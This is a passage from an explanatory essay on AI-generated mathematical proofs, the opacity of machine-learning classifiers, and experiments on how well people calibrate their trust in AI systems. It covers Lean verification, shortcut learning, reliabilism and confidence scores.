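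Neither result will speed up any software soon. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated when OpenAI's method begins to differ from exhaustive search (trying every setting). Even the faster of the method's two versions differs only for inputs of at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Nobody could ever observe the method beating exhaustive search on an actual problem, so a model could not have learned that it does from solved problems. The model had to reach that conclusion through an argument about all cases, which makes the result unusually informative about generalisation.

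Ten days later, OpenAI published its refutation and a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A wave can focus very sharply, but the conjecture, which dates from 1991, says that it can do so only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than the worst case. This implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" that specialists still have to turn into understanding.

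A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below any given number can be from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on it with Claude for months. He released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an exact statement of the hypothesis, and volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof.

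Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Almost nobody knows why the proof works. Like many users of machine learning, mathematicians have an answer without a readable reason for it, but they can be sure of this answer because the proof was checked in Lean.

### Old methods, new combinations

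These results rule out the simplest sceptical view, that language models only repeat stored answers, because there was no existing proof to repeat. But a model could still have found important pieces of one. In September 2026, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, led to a dispute over this possibility. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been pursuing a related route with Alpöge, and said that drafts entered into OpenAI's Codex tool might be relevant. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (2026) that the company had not used their prompts or proofs to prompt its models. But OpenAI did not rule out that de-identified usage data had improved the models, as The Rundown AI points out. The three later proofs have not led to a similar dispute, but outsiders can't inspect the training data for those either.

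How much each proof owes to earlier work is harder to establish, and the answer seems to differ from case to case.

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang Liang, 2026) reports that Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case of local smoothing in 2019, and that Wang and Joshua Zahl settled the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. It says the key to the general proof was an auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed for the purpose. The equation is a new mathematical object, but introducing an auxiliary equation to solve a hard problem is one of the oldest techniques in analysis.

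The 3-SAT paper lists 92 references. One of them, by Björklund and Kaski in 2024, had already linked tensors (tables of numbers with several dimensions) to the hardness of search problems by showing that a conjecture about tensors and an assumption about the hardness of another search problem could not both be true. Other references concern the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system better known from algebra and physics. The list doesn't show which of these works the argument needs. Models at two companies reached the result on the same day, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already available, although it may only mean that both companies gave their strongest models the problem at about the same time.

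The proof of the Riemann hypothesis owes the most to people. According to Anthropic, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked in August, and instead found a related result that extended other mathematicians' ideas. Alpöge then guided the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports, from his account, that he moved from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) identifies the suggestion as a chain of "theta lifts". These are a standard construction in number theory, so Claude contributed a way of stringing them together. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

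All this reaches at least the fourth step on the ladder of generalisation, combining known parts in new ways, and does so on a scale that no person had managed. Whether any of it amounts to forming new concepts depends on what counts as a new concept, which mathematicians would have trouble deciding even for their own work. One could test this by training a model without the relevant literature, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings from CLIP's training data. For a frontier model, that would be very expensive, and it would be hard to decide which parts of number theory to leave out.

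The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a clearer case of extending a known method. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported on 19 November that the record rank was 29 in 2024, and that AI-assisted searches raised it to 30 and 31 in August 2026 and later to 32. Samuel Li, one of the participants, estimated that he and others searched through about 10¹⁹ curves. All the new records rely on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, slicing a particular surface in the right way, though Li also found several other surfaces that work similarly well.

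Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that settling this would take a new idea, and her collaborator Lewis Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has one. AI has not settled the question, but this is weak evidence of a limit on what it can do, because people are just as stuck. One day after the column appeared, Alpöge, who had helped to find the first rank-30 curve, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

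Selective reporting also matters less here than it first seems, because a single correct proof of an open conjecture is enough to show that a model can sometimes go beyond stored answers. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt each, and reported in May that its earlier solution of a famous geometry problem came from a trial on a whole collection of problems. The published proofs are correct however many problems the models attempted, but they don't show how often the models succeed. If the models attempted 400 problems to get 377 results, they are very reliable, but if they attempted 40,000, they succeed about one time in a hundred.

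### Why a prover can succeed where a classifier fails

Ink helped the skin-cancer classifier match its training labels. In use, the classifier scores each picture in a single pass and can't review its answer. The models that found the proofs had trained on a vast range of material and could use millions of tokens on one problem, trying another approach when they detected that one had failed. The same generation of models also did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

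The check at the end makes the greatest difference. If a model has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. Lean will identify any correct proof, however many wrong ones the model produces, so the reliability of the final answer depends on Lean rather than on the model. Running the skin-cancer classifier 500 times on the same picture would produce the same answer each time, without any check on whether it was right.

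A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a held-out test, but Lean accepts a proof only if it covers every case the theorem mentions. Lean rejects an argument that holds only for the numbers people have looked at. People can therefore trust a theorem that a model proved without knowing what rule the model followed, whereas a doctor who sees a score for a mole would still want to know whether it came from the mole or the ink.

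So the mathematical results are a poor reason to trust the same models with X-rays. A large model may well read X-rays better than the classifiers of 2018 did, but it would have to do so without a checker, and Kauffmann's results show that broad training doesn't remove shortcuts by itself. Medicine has its own checks, such as biopsies, which usually settle whether a mole was cancerous. But a biopsy happens only after someone has decided to cut the mole out, and doctors can't perform 500 of them on a patient while a model searches for a better answer.

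## Why opacity makes it hard to know how far to trust a system

A doctor may be unable to tell whether a classifier's melanoma score came from the mole or from the ink around it. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three reasons for this kind of opacity, and what would help depends on the reason. The company that sells the classifier may keep its workings secret, in which case a law or a contract could force it to disclose them. The doctor may lack the expertise to understand what the company discloses; if so, a specialist could help. Or the classifier may be too complex for anyone to follow, because it works with mathematics in a huge number of dimensions and people don't reason that way.

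Philosophers usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if a human being could never know them all. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) divides this knowledge into having access to the steps and being able to check them. People can access every weight in an open network but still can't check whether it relies on moles or ink.

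In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel separates three kinds of knowledge about a program: knowledge of the algorithm (the general rule that turns inputs into outputs), of the structure (how the code carries out that rule) and of the run (what happened on one occasion, with a particular machine and data). People can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but nobody knew the code contained errors until a team compared the packages' results. A telescope carried by a balloon can run faultless code and still record false data because cosmic rays corrupt its electronics.

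A neural network's algorithm is hard to understand. An engineer could trace how every neuron in a small network responds to a picture and so predict the network's answer, but this would not explain why the network classifies pictures correctly or how much each neuron contributes. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys later called this representational opacity, meaning that nobody can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about.

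Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training is opaque too, even to designers who can watch every weight change. Small differences in the starting weights can grow, each adjustment affects the next, and the outcome depends on the particular training data. The random seed had a similar effect on the transformers that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles. Knowing how engineers trained a classifier is therefore not enough to work out which rule it learned. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity cannot be removed without changing how networks learn.

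What people learn about a system may soon be out of date. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that developers who retrain a system every few weeks or months may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding what an update has changed.

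### Two classifiers with the same record

As with the same-different program, two systems can follow different rules and have the same record. In an invented example, Hospital A has a classifier that looks for a disease in scans, and the staff know that it is one of two products but not which. One product reads the tissue, while the other reads a mark that one of A's scanners leaves on its pictures. The sickest patients usually go to that scanner. Hospital B wants to use the same classifier but has different scanners.

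| | Right at hospital A | Right at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads tissue | 95% | 93% |
| Classifier that reads the mark | 95% | 55% |

Suppose the staff begin with even odds between the two. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new result:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if it reads tissue) / (chance of this result if it reads the mark)

At A, a right answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 and a wrong answer by 0.05/0.05. Both equal 1, so the odds are still even after ten cases or ten million. The staff grow more and more certain that the classifier is 95 per cent right at A, but they learn nothing about how it will do at B. Their expected accuracy there remains

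0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 55% = 74%,

which is far too low for one product and far too high for the other.

Cases from B do move the odds. A right answer there multiplies them by 0.93/0.55, or about 1.7, and a wrong answer by 0.07/0.45, or about 0.16. If the classifier gets 18 of 20 cases right, the odds in favour of tissue are

(0.93/0.55)¹⁸ × (0.07/0.45)² ≈ 12,770 × 0.0242 ≈ 309 to 1,

and the expected accuracy at B rises to almost 93 per cent. If it gets only 11 right, the odds are about 58,000 to 1 in favour of the mark. Twenty cases are seldom misleading. If the staff conclude that the classifier reads tissue whenever it gets at least 16 right, they will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time with the product that reads the mark and about 1 per cent of the time with the other.

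The staff can do this without looking inside the classifier. Varied testing can replace some insight into how it works, as long as the tests include conditions in which the possible rules give different results. The staff may not need another hospital's scans, because they could crop the mark out of A's own scans and see whether accuracy falls, much as researchers did with the ink in pictures of moles.

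The calculation uses only the number of right answers, so it misses any pattern in the errors. The classifier that reads the mark makes mistakes at A when a healthy patient has the mark or a sick one lacks it. Someone who already suspected the mark could look up those cases to find out which product the hospital has.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation considers only two rules. A third product might use some feature common to the scans at A and B but absent at hospital C. If it is right in 93 per cent of cases at B, no number of cases from B will distinguish it from the product that uses tissue. The staff can rule out a shortcut only with a test that would expose it, and without seeing inside the classifier they have to guess which shortcuts to test for. DeGrave and colleagues gave the same warning about COVID-19 classifiers.

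### How researchers measure trust

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people work with machines, described trust as calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues added the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that trust would fall if the system became less trustworthy. The trust of the staff at hospital A doesn't meet this condition when they recommend their classifier to hospital B. If someone secretly replaced the product that reads tissue with the one that reads the mark, the record at A would look the same and the staff would recommend the classifier just as strongly.

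Asking people how much they trust a system overall is simple, but it can't show whether their trust varies from case to case. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, therefore collected both overall and case-by-case trust ratings from a representative sample of 418 people in the UK. Each person saw a classifier's output for 15 pictures of skin: a melanoma score, a score for how closely the picture resembled the training data, and a saliency map, which marks the pixels said to have influenced the answer.

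For every picture, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. They also completed a questionnaire about the whole system before and after the task. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between these ratings and the classifier's actual performance, such as its accuracy on the 15 pictures the person had seen. They paid a bonus for accurate estimates, so nobody gained by simply reporting high or low trust. However, participants found it hard to separate trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, so the three ratings may partly reflect one general impression.

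Ratings also don't show what people would do. Researchers measure reliance by recording whether users accept or reject each answer. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a user responds as follows.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5 per cent. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent.

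This user makes the right decision in 80 cases, by accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer without looking would also be right 80 times, so the user's checking brings no overall improvement. The user and the system therefore lack complementarity, in which a person and a system do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes complementarity as one indicator that their joint results are reliable.

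Accepting fewer answers doesn't necessarily help. If the user accepted 80 of the 100 answers at random, to match the model's average accuracy, they would on average accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Over-reliance would still be 80 per cent, and under-reliance would rise to 20 per cent. The user has to identify which answers are likely to be wrong, which is difficult without knowing what the model relies on.

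Over-reliance is hardest to measure in very accurate systems, because they make few mistakes. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, researchers need about 2,000 cases to collect 20 wrong answers. They can instead select cases so that errors are more common, as Ventura and colleagues did by including a confident wrong prediction in every set of 15. But people may treat a system differently when it makes more mistakes than it would in use.

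### Can a good record replace transparency?

Durán and Formanek argue that people can have good reason to believe a result without being able to follow how a computer produced it. In their view, called computational reliabilism, it is enough that the result comes from a reliable process, one that tends to give true results. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow. They were writing about computer simulations, and they list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of its code and results, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

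Medicine offers some support for this. Alex London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medical AI, but add that a reliable result alone doesn't justify a doctor in acting on it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes a similar case for trusting an opaque military system that has always worked as intended in tests under a great many conditions. It also observes that an explanation doesn't remove the need for trust, because the user then has to trust the explanation.

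The main difficulty is knowing how far a system's track record extends. According to Durán and Formanek, a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one. But hospital B may be similar to hospital A if the classifier uses the tissue in an image, and very different if it uses the scanner's mark. Users of an opaque classifier don't know which it uses, so they can't judge whether the hospitals are similar in the relevant way. Doctors had the same problem in principle with aspirin, but they had given it to a great variety of patients, and human bodies don't change overnight as a hospital's scanners can.

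A system's track record can mislead even when its code is readable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after about 37 seconds of flight. Its navigation system reused software that had always worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had a different trajectory, and the value for its horizontal velocity was too large for a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. The successes on Ariane 4 were evidence about a different flight path. A formal check of the code, covering every value it might receive, would have caught the error.

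Another objection, from Humphreys, is that a single serious error could be reason enough to stop calling a program reliable, even if it hardly changes the program's accuracy. For example, a face-recognition program with an excellent record of identifying suspects might name an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. This explains what went wrong but is of limited help beforehand, because people may learn only after the error that an indicator was missing.

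Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, accepts that a high score is not enough. He discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954 on more than 1,850 identity photographs. As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. They took this as evidence that the original result was sound. But the classifier that reads the scanner's mark would pass the same check, because random labels would also break the link between the mark and the disease. The check shows that something in the pictures correlates with the labels, but that could be a shortcut.

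Durán rejects the face classifier because nothing in the study of crime supports judging people by their faces. In his fuller account, a system's reliability depends on its technical performance, its connection with scientific knowledge and its acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and testing. He also concedes that a system may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations often differed from those of doctors in South Korea and Denmark. These additions strengthen his position but also bring it closer to his opponents'. To judge whether a classifier's method fits what scientists know about a disease, somebody needs some idea of what the classifier bases its output on.

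Reliabilism also seems to support following whichever is more reliable when a doctor and a model disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* objects that most experts are not ready to say that the models are more reliable than doctors. The two classifiers show a further problem. Suppose a doctor at B is right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, and her mistakes are independent of the classifier's. If the classifier reads tissue, she and the classifier disagree in about 16 per cent of cases, and the classifier is right in 60 per cent of those. If it reads the mark, they disagree in 46 per cent, and it is right in only 12 per cent of those. Going by the record from A, she would defer in either situation. The rate of disagreement would be a better guide, since a doctor who disagrees with nearly half the answers has good reason to suspect a shortcut.

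Cynthia Rudin took the opposite position in 2019, arguing that developers should build models for high-stakes decisions that people can understand from the start, because explanations added to an opaque model afterwards can misdescribe it. She also disputed the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate. If hospital A's classifier were a short list of weighted factors, the staff would find the scanner's mark on the list without needing any cases from B. But such a model is easier to build from a dozen medical measurements than from the pixels of a scan, and it can still go wrong at B for a reason that nobody spotted in the list.

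Creel thinks a system's record matters but that people should still seek transparency. Often they have no independent way to check a result, so an error may show up only if they examine how the system reached it. They also don't need every kind of transparency at once. Knowing how hospital A collected its data would help them find out whether its classifier might use the scanner's mark, even if nobody could interpret any of the classifier's weights.

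Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, keep the reliabilist approach but apply it to the user and the system together. In their example, a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%". A developer who knows the software's limits will treat the label with some caution, while a new user may take it as certain, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. They also argue that the required reliability should rise with the harm a mistake could do.

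The robot also maps radiation, using a method designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who knows this can trust the map in an ordinary room and be wary of it in a contaminated laboratory, without understanding how it works. But somebody has to know the limit and tell the officer. Schmidt and Blatt would give this job to independent certifiers, who would receive a description of the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems its developers expect. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliabilism can't avoid every question of transparency. This is the most convincing version of reliabilism, because it gives users a way to learn where a good record stops applying. It works less well for a network whose limits its own developers don't know.

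### People are opaque too

Human decisions are opaque too. Doctors, for example, can't fully explain how they recognise a melanoma. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people who demand transparency from algorithms are therefore applying a double standard. Crooked Timber (2026) notes that many processes in our own brains fit Humphreys's definition of opacity, because we know what goes in and what comes out but not what happens in between. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* concludes that trust has arguably never required transparency.

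The comparison with doctors shows that full transparency is too much to ask. But people can infer less from a classifier's good record than from a doctor's, for the reason Chollet gave about chess programs. It would be very surprising to learn that a doctor who did well at hospital A had all along been relying on a mark left by the scanner. Networks have done this often enough that users have to consider it.

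United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* points out that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and sometimes overturn it, whereas an algorithm may make millions of decisions a day with far weaker means of redress. A doctor's explanation of her decision may be wrong, but her colleagues can check it. A second doctor can also catch her mistake, because doctors are unlikely all to use the same shortcut. If hospitals use copies of one classifier, however, a second opinion from another copy will repeat the first one's mistake.

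## Experiments on how well people calibrate their trust

The staff at hospital A had thousands of cases by which to judge their classifier. Most people who use a language model judge it by a handful of answers, then decide what else to ask it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. (Keyon Vafa also led the study of planetary orbits.)

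### From one answer to the next

Each participant in the survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and ranged from law and chemistry to puzzles about footballers who swap positions. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgements.

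For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose questions for later rounds. BERT predicted whether people would revise their estimate with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right, so people evidently generalise in fairly consistent ways. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46 per cent) than after a right one (32 per cent). For example, they may well doubt a model's knowledge of chemistry if it gets a simple question about colour wrong, but a correct answer doesn't convince them that it knows chemistry.

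A language model's success on one problem can be a poor guide to whether it will solve a similar or easier one, though this is a sensible way to judge a person. Llama-2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong. It kept track of the players in one football puzzle but failed to do so in another with almost the same wording.

A more capable model can lead people to make more mistakes. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who tries both may give the weaker model only arithmetic, where it is always right, and trust the stronger one with all three subjects. If the three are equally common, the stronger model will be right only two-thirds of the time. It still gives more right answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a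 wrong answer does.

Vafa and colleagues built this cost into a score. Let b be a person's belief, after seeing one answer, that the model will get another question right. The score for that question is

b if the model is right, and α · (1 − b) if it is wrong.

They divided the total by its highest possible value, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. α = 1 describes a user who relies on the model whenever b is above 50 per cent, and α = 99 describes a user who relies on it only when b is above 99 per cent. The table shows the scores for four of the eight models they tested.

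| | Relies above 50% | Relies above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when errors carried little weight, but worst when they carried a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence. However, the differences in the last column are tiny. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model got wrong, and a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given the model, whether Alpaca or GPT-4, a chance of just over 60 per cent of answering those questions correctly. BERT also estimated the beliefs used in this calculation, and each score came from 500 pairs of questions. The ranking roughly follows the size of the models, so it may not be due to chance, but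 the data better support the more modest conclusion that people had about as much confidence in strong models as in weak ones on the questions each got wrong.

Other experiments have found similar habits. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI system that was good at one kind of task to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices that GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, they overestimated how similar its choices were to human choices.

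If people judge models as they judge one another, they should lose more trust in a model that fails at an easy task than in one that fails at a hard task. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

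The size of the bids also indicates how likely participants thought the tool was to succeed. For someone who cares only about the average gain, a bid of 27 cents implies a belief that the tool has a 54 per cent chance of success, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42 per cent. The tool's success rate in the demonstration had been 90 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, so a fall of 40 points lowered the implied belief by only 12. Some of this caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well, and because many people dislike gambling.

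### Accuracy figures

Developers often publish a model's accuracy on a held-out test. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines how people use such a figure once they have also seen the model at work. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people read about participants in real speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some received no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 cases, they learned their own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

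Yin and colleagues counted how often people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer. The model's stated accuracy explained 6.1 per cent of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback and 1.4 per cent afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents for every right answer made no detectable difference.

The other two experiments varied the model's record on the first 20 cases. Among 757 new participants, those who had seen the model get only 55 per cent right switched about equally often whether its stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent, but after a perfect record the stated accuracy still affected how often people switched. Among another 1,042 people, a better record led to more switching whether the stated accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent.

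People are right to give weight to what they observe, because the cases they see may differ from those in the held-out test. But 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time in the long run will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13 per cent of the time, so an observed accuracy of 80 per cent is only weak evidence against a stated accuracy of 90 per cent. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) describes people's heavy reliance on such a short record as potentially irrational.

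Explaining a system's stated accuracy more clearly may not help people much in deciding when to rely on it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but people who understood it better did not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately.

### Confidence scores and calibrated probabilities

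An accuracy figure is an average, so it can't help a user decide which answers to doubt. Many models can also give a confidence score for each answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, a weather model is calibrated if it rains on about 80 per cent of the days when the model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, and its other percentages match in the same way. Neural networks are often overconfident, so when one gives a 90 per cent chance of rain, it may rain only 70 per cent of the time.

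A calibrated score can still be useless. In a place where it rains on half of all days, a model that gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose a day for an outdoor wedding. A score may also be calibrated for one population but not another. For example, the classifier that reads the scanner's mark could have calibrated scores at hospital A and badly misleading ones at hospital B.

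Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use a model's confidence scores. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, the participants made a prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". These participants chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent. The others relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. By this measure, showing the scores improved how well people calibrated their trust.

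It did not improve the final decisions. On their own, people were right in 65 per cent of cases and the model in 75 per cent. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. Suppose a model is right 55 per cent of the time on the cases where it is least sure, and a person is right 52 per cent of the time on the same cases. A user who wisely distrusts the model there and decides alone will be three percentage points less accurate. Calibrated trust leads to better decisions only if the user has a better alternative to the model's answer. In some groups, people could see the marital status of the person in each case and knew that the model could not, but this made no significant difference.

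Rechkemmer and Yin added confidence scores to the speed-dating task, with less favourable results. Higher scores made people think a prediction was more likely to be right but did not reliably make them follow it. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Rechkemmer and Yin assigned each person to a model with generally high or generally low confidence, while Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence from case to case.

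Another possible obstacle is that people don't take probabilities at face value. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the probability that a person perceives when the true one is p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

One estimate for people in the United States puts γ at 0.71, which means that 90 per cent feels like 79 per cent and 10 per cent feels like 17 per cent. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried reversing this distortion. If a calibrated model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, their system displays about 90 per cent, so that people feel it as 80.

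Nizri and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 150 people rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity based on a rain forecast. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each loan application. Some participants saw scores from an uncalibrated network, which differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans. Others saw calibrated scores, which differed by less than one point on average. Calibration made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the scores. When the researchers also applied the prospect-theory correction to the calibrated scores, decisions followed the scores significantly more closely than with calibration alone.

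Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely people agreed with the model, which does not show whether they made better decisions. Their correction also displays deliberately wrong numbers, so an insurer who put a displayed "90 per cent" into a calculation would get the wrong premium. The corrected scores changed people's decisions but not their stated trust, which was about the same with every method except when the researchers paired the scores with random outcomes.

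### When the answer comes with an explanation

Chatbots usually answer in fluent prose with no confidence score, so readers have to judge from the wording how sure the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well people do this. They worked out each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Then they showed 301 people questions with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

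Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely the two match the models' accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. When people read the models' usual explanations, they tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the explanation began with words that matched the model's internal confidence, such as a statement of uncertainty when that confidence was low.

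The choice of questions probably exaggerated people's overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. Someone who knew from experience that a chatbot usually gets such questions right would have looked overconfident on this set. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because a reader who expects too much of every answer could still rate the right ones higher. The gap shows that the models contained information about their own likely errors that did not reach the reader.

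### Fifteen pictures of skin

In their skin-cancer experiment, Ventura and colleagues tested whether a good introduction to a system can calibrate trust in advance. They randomly gave each participant one of five introductions to the classifier, then one of five sets of pictures. The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, combining the ratings for trust and trustworthiness.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions |
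|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two examples of confident predictions | 70 |
| Two examples of unsure predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, and a demonstration of limitations | 73 |

The demonstration showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same mole could greatly change the classifier's output. People who received this warning nonetheless trusted the predictions about six points more than those who saw no examples, which was the only significant difference in trust between the groups. They also rated the predictions' accuracy about six points higher. Perhaps disclosing this weakness made the system seem more honest, but the experiment did not test this.

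Whether the extra trust counts as better calibration depends on how good the classifier was, which Ventura and colleagues measured in six ways. They report that only the disclosure of limitations reliably affected calibration on the case-by-case ratings. "Reliably" is somewhat too strong, because the group that received the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on only three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. On the general questionnaire about the system, the difference disappeared once they controlled for people's existing readiness to trust such systems. In each of the five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the classifier's accuracy on the pictures seen, so by that measure no introduction was clearly better than another.

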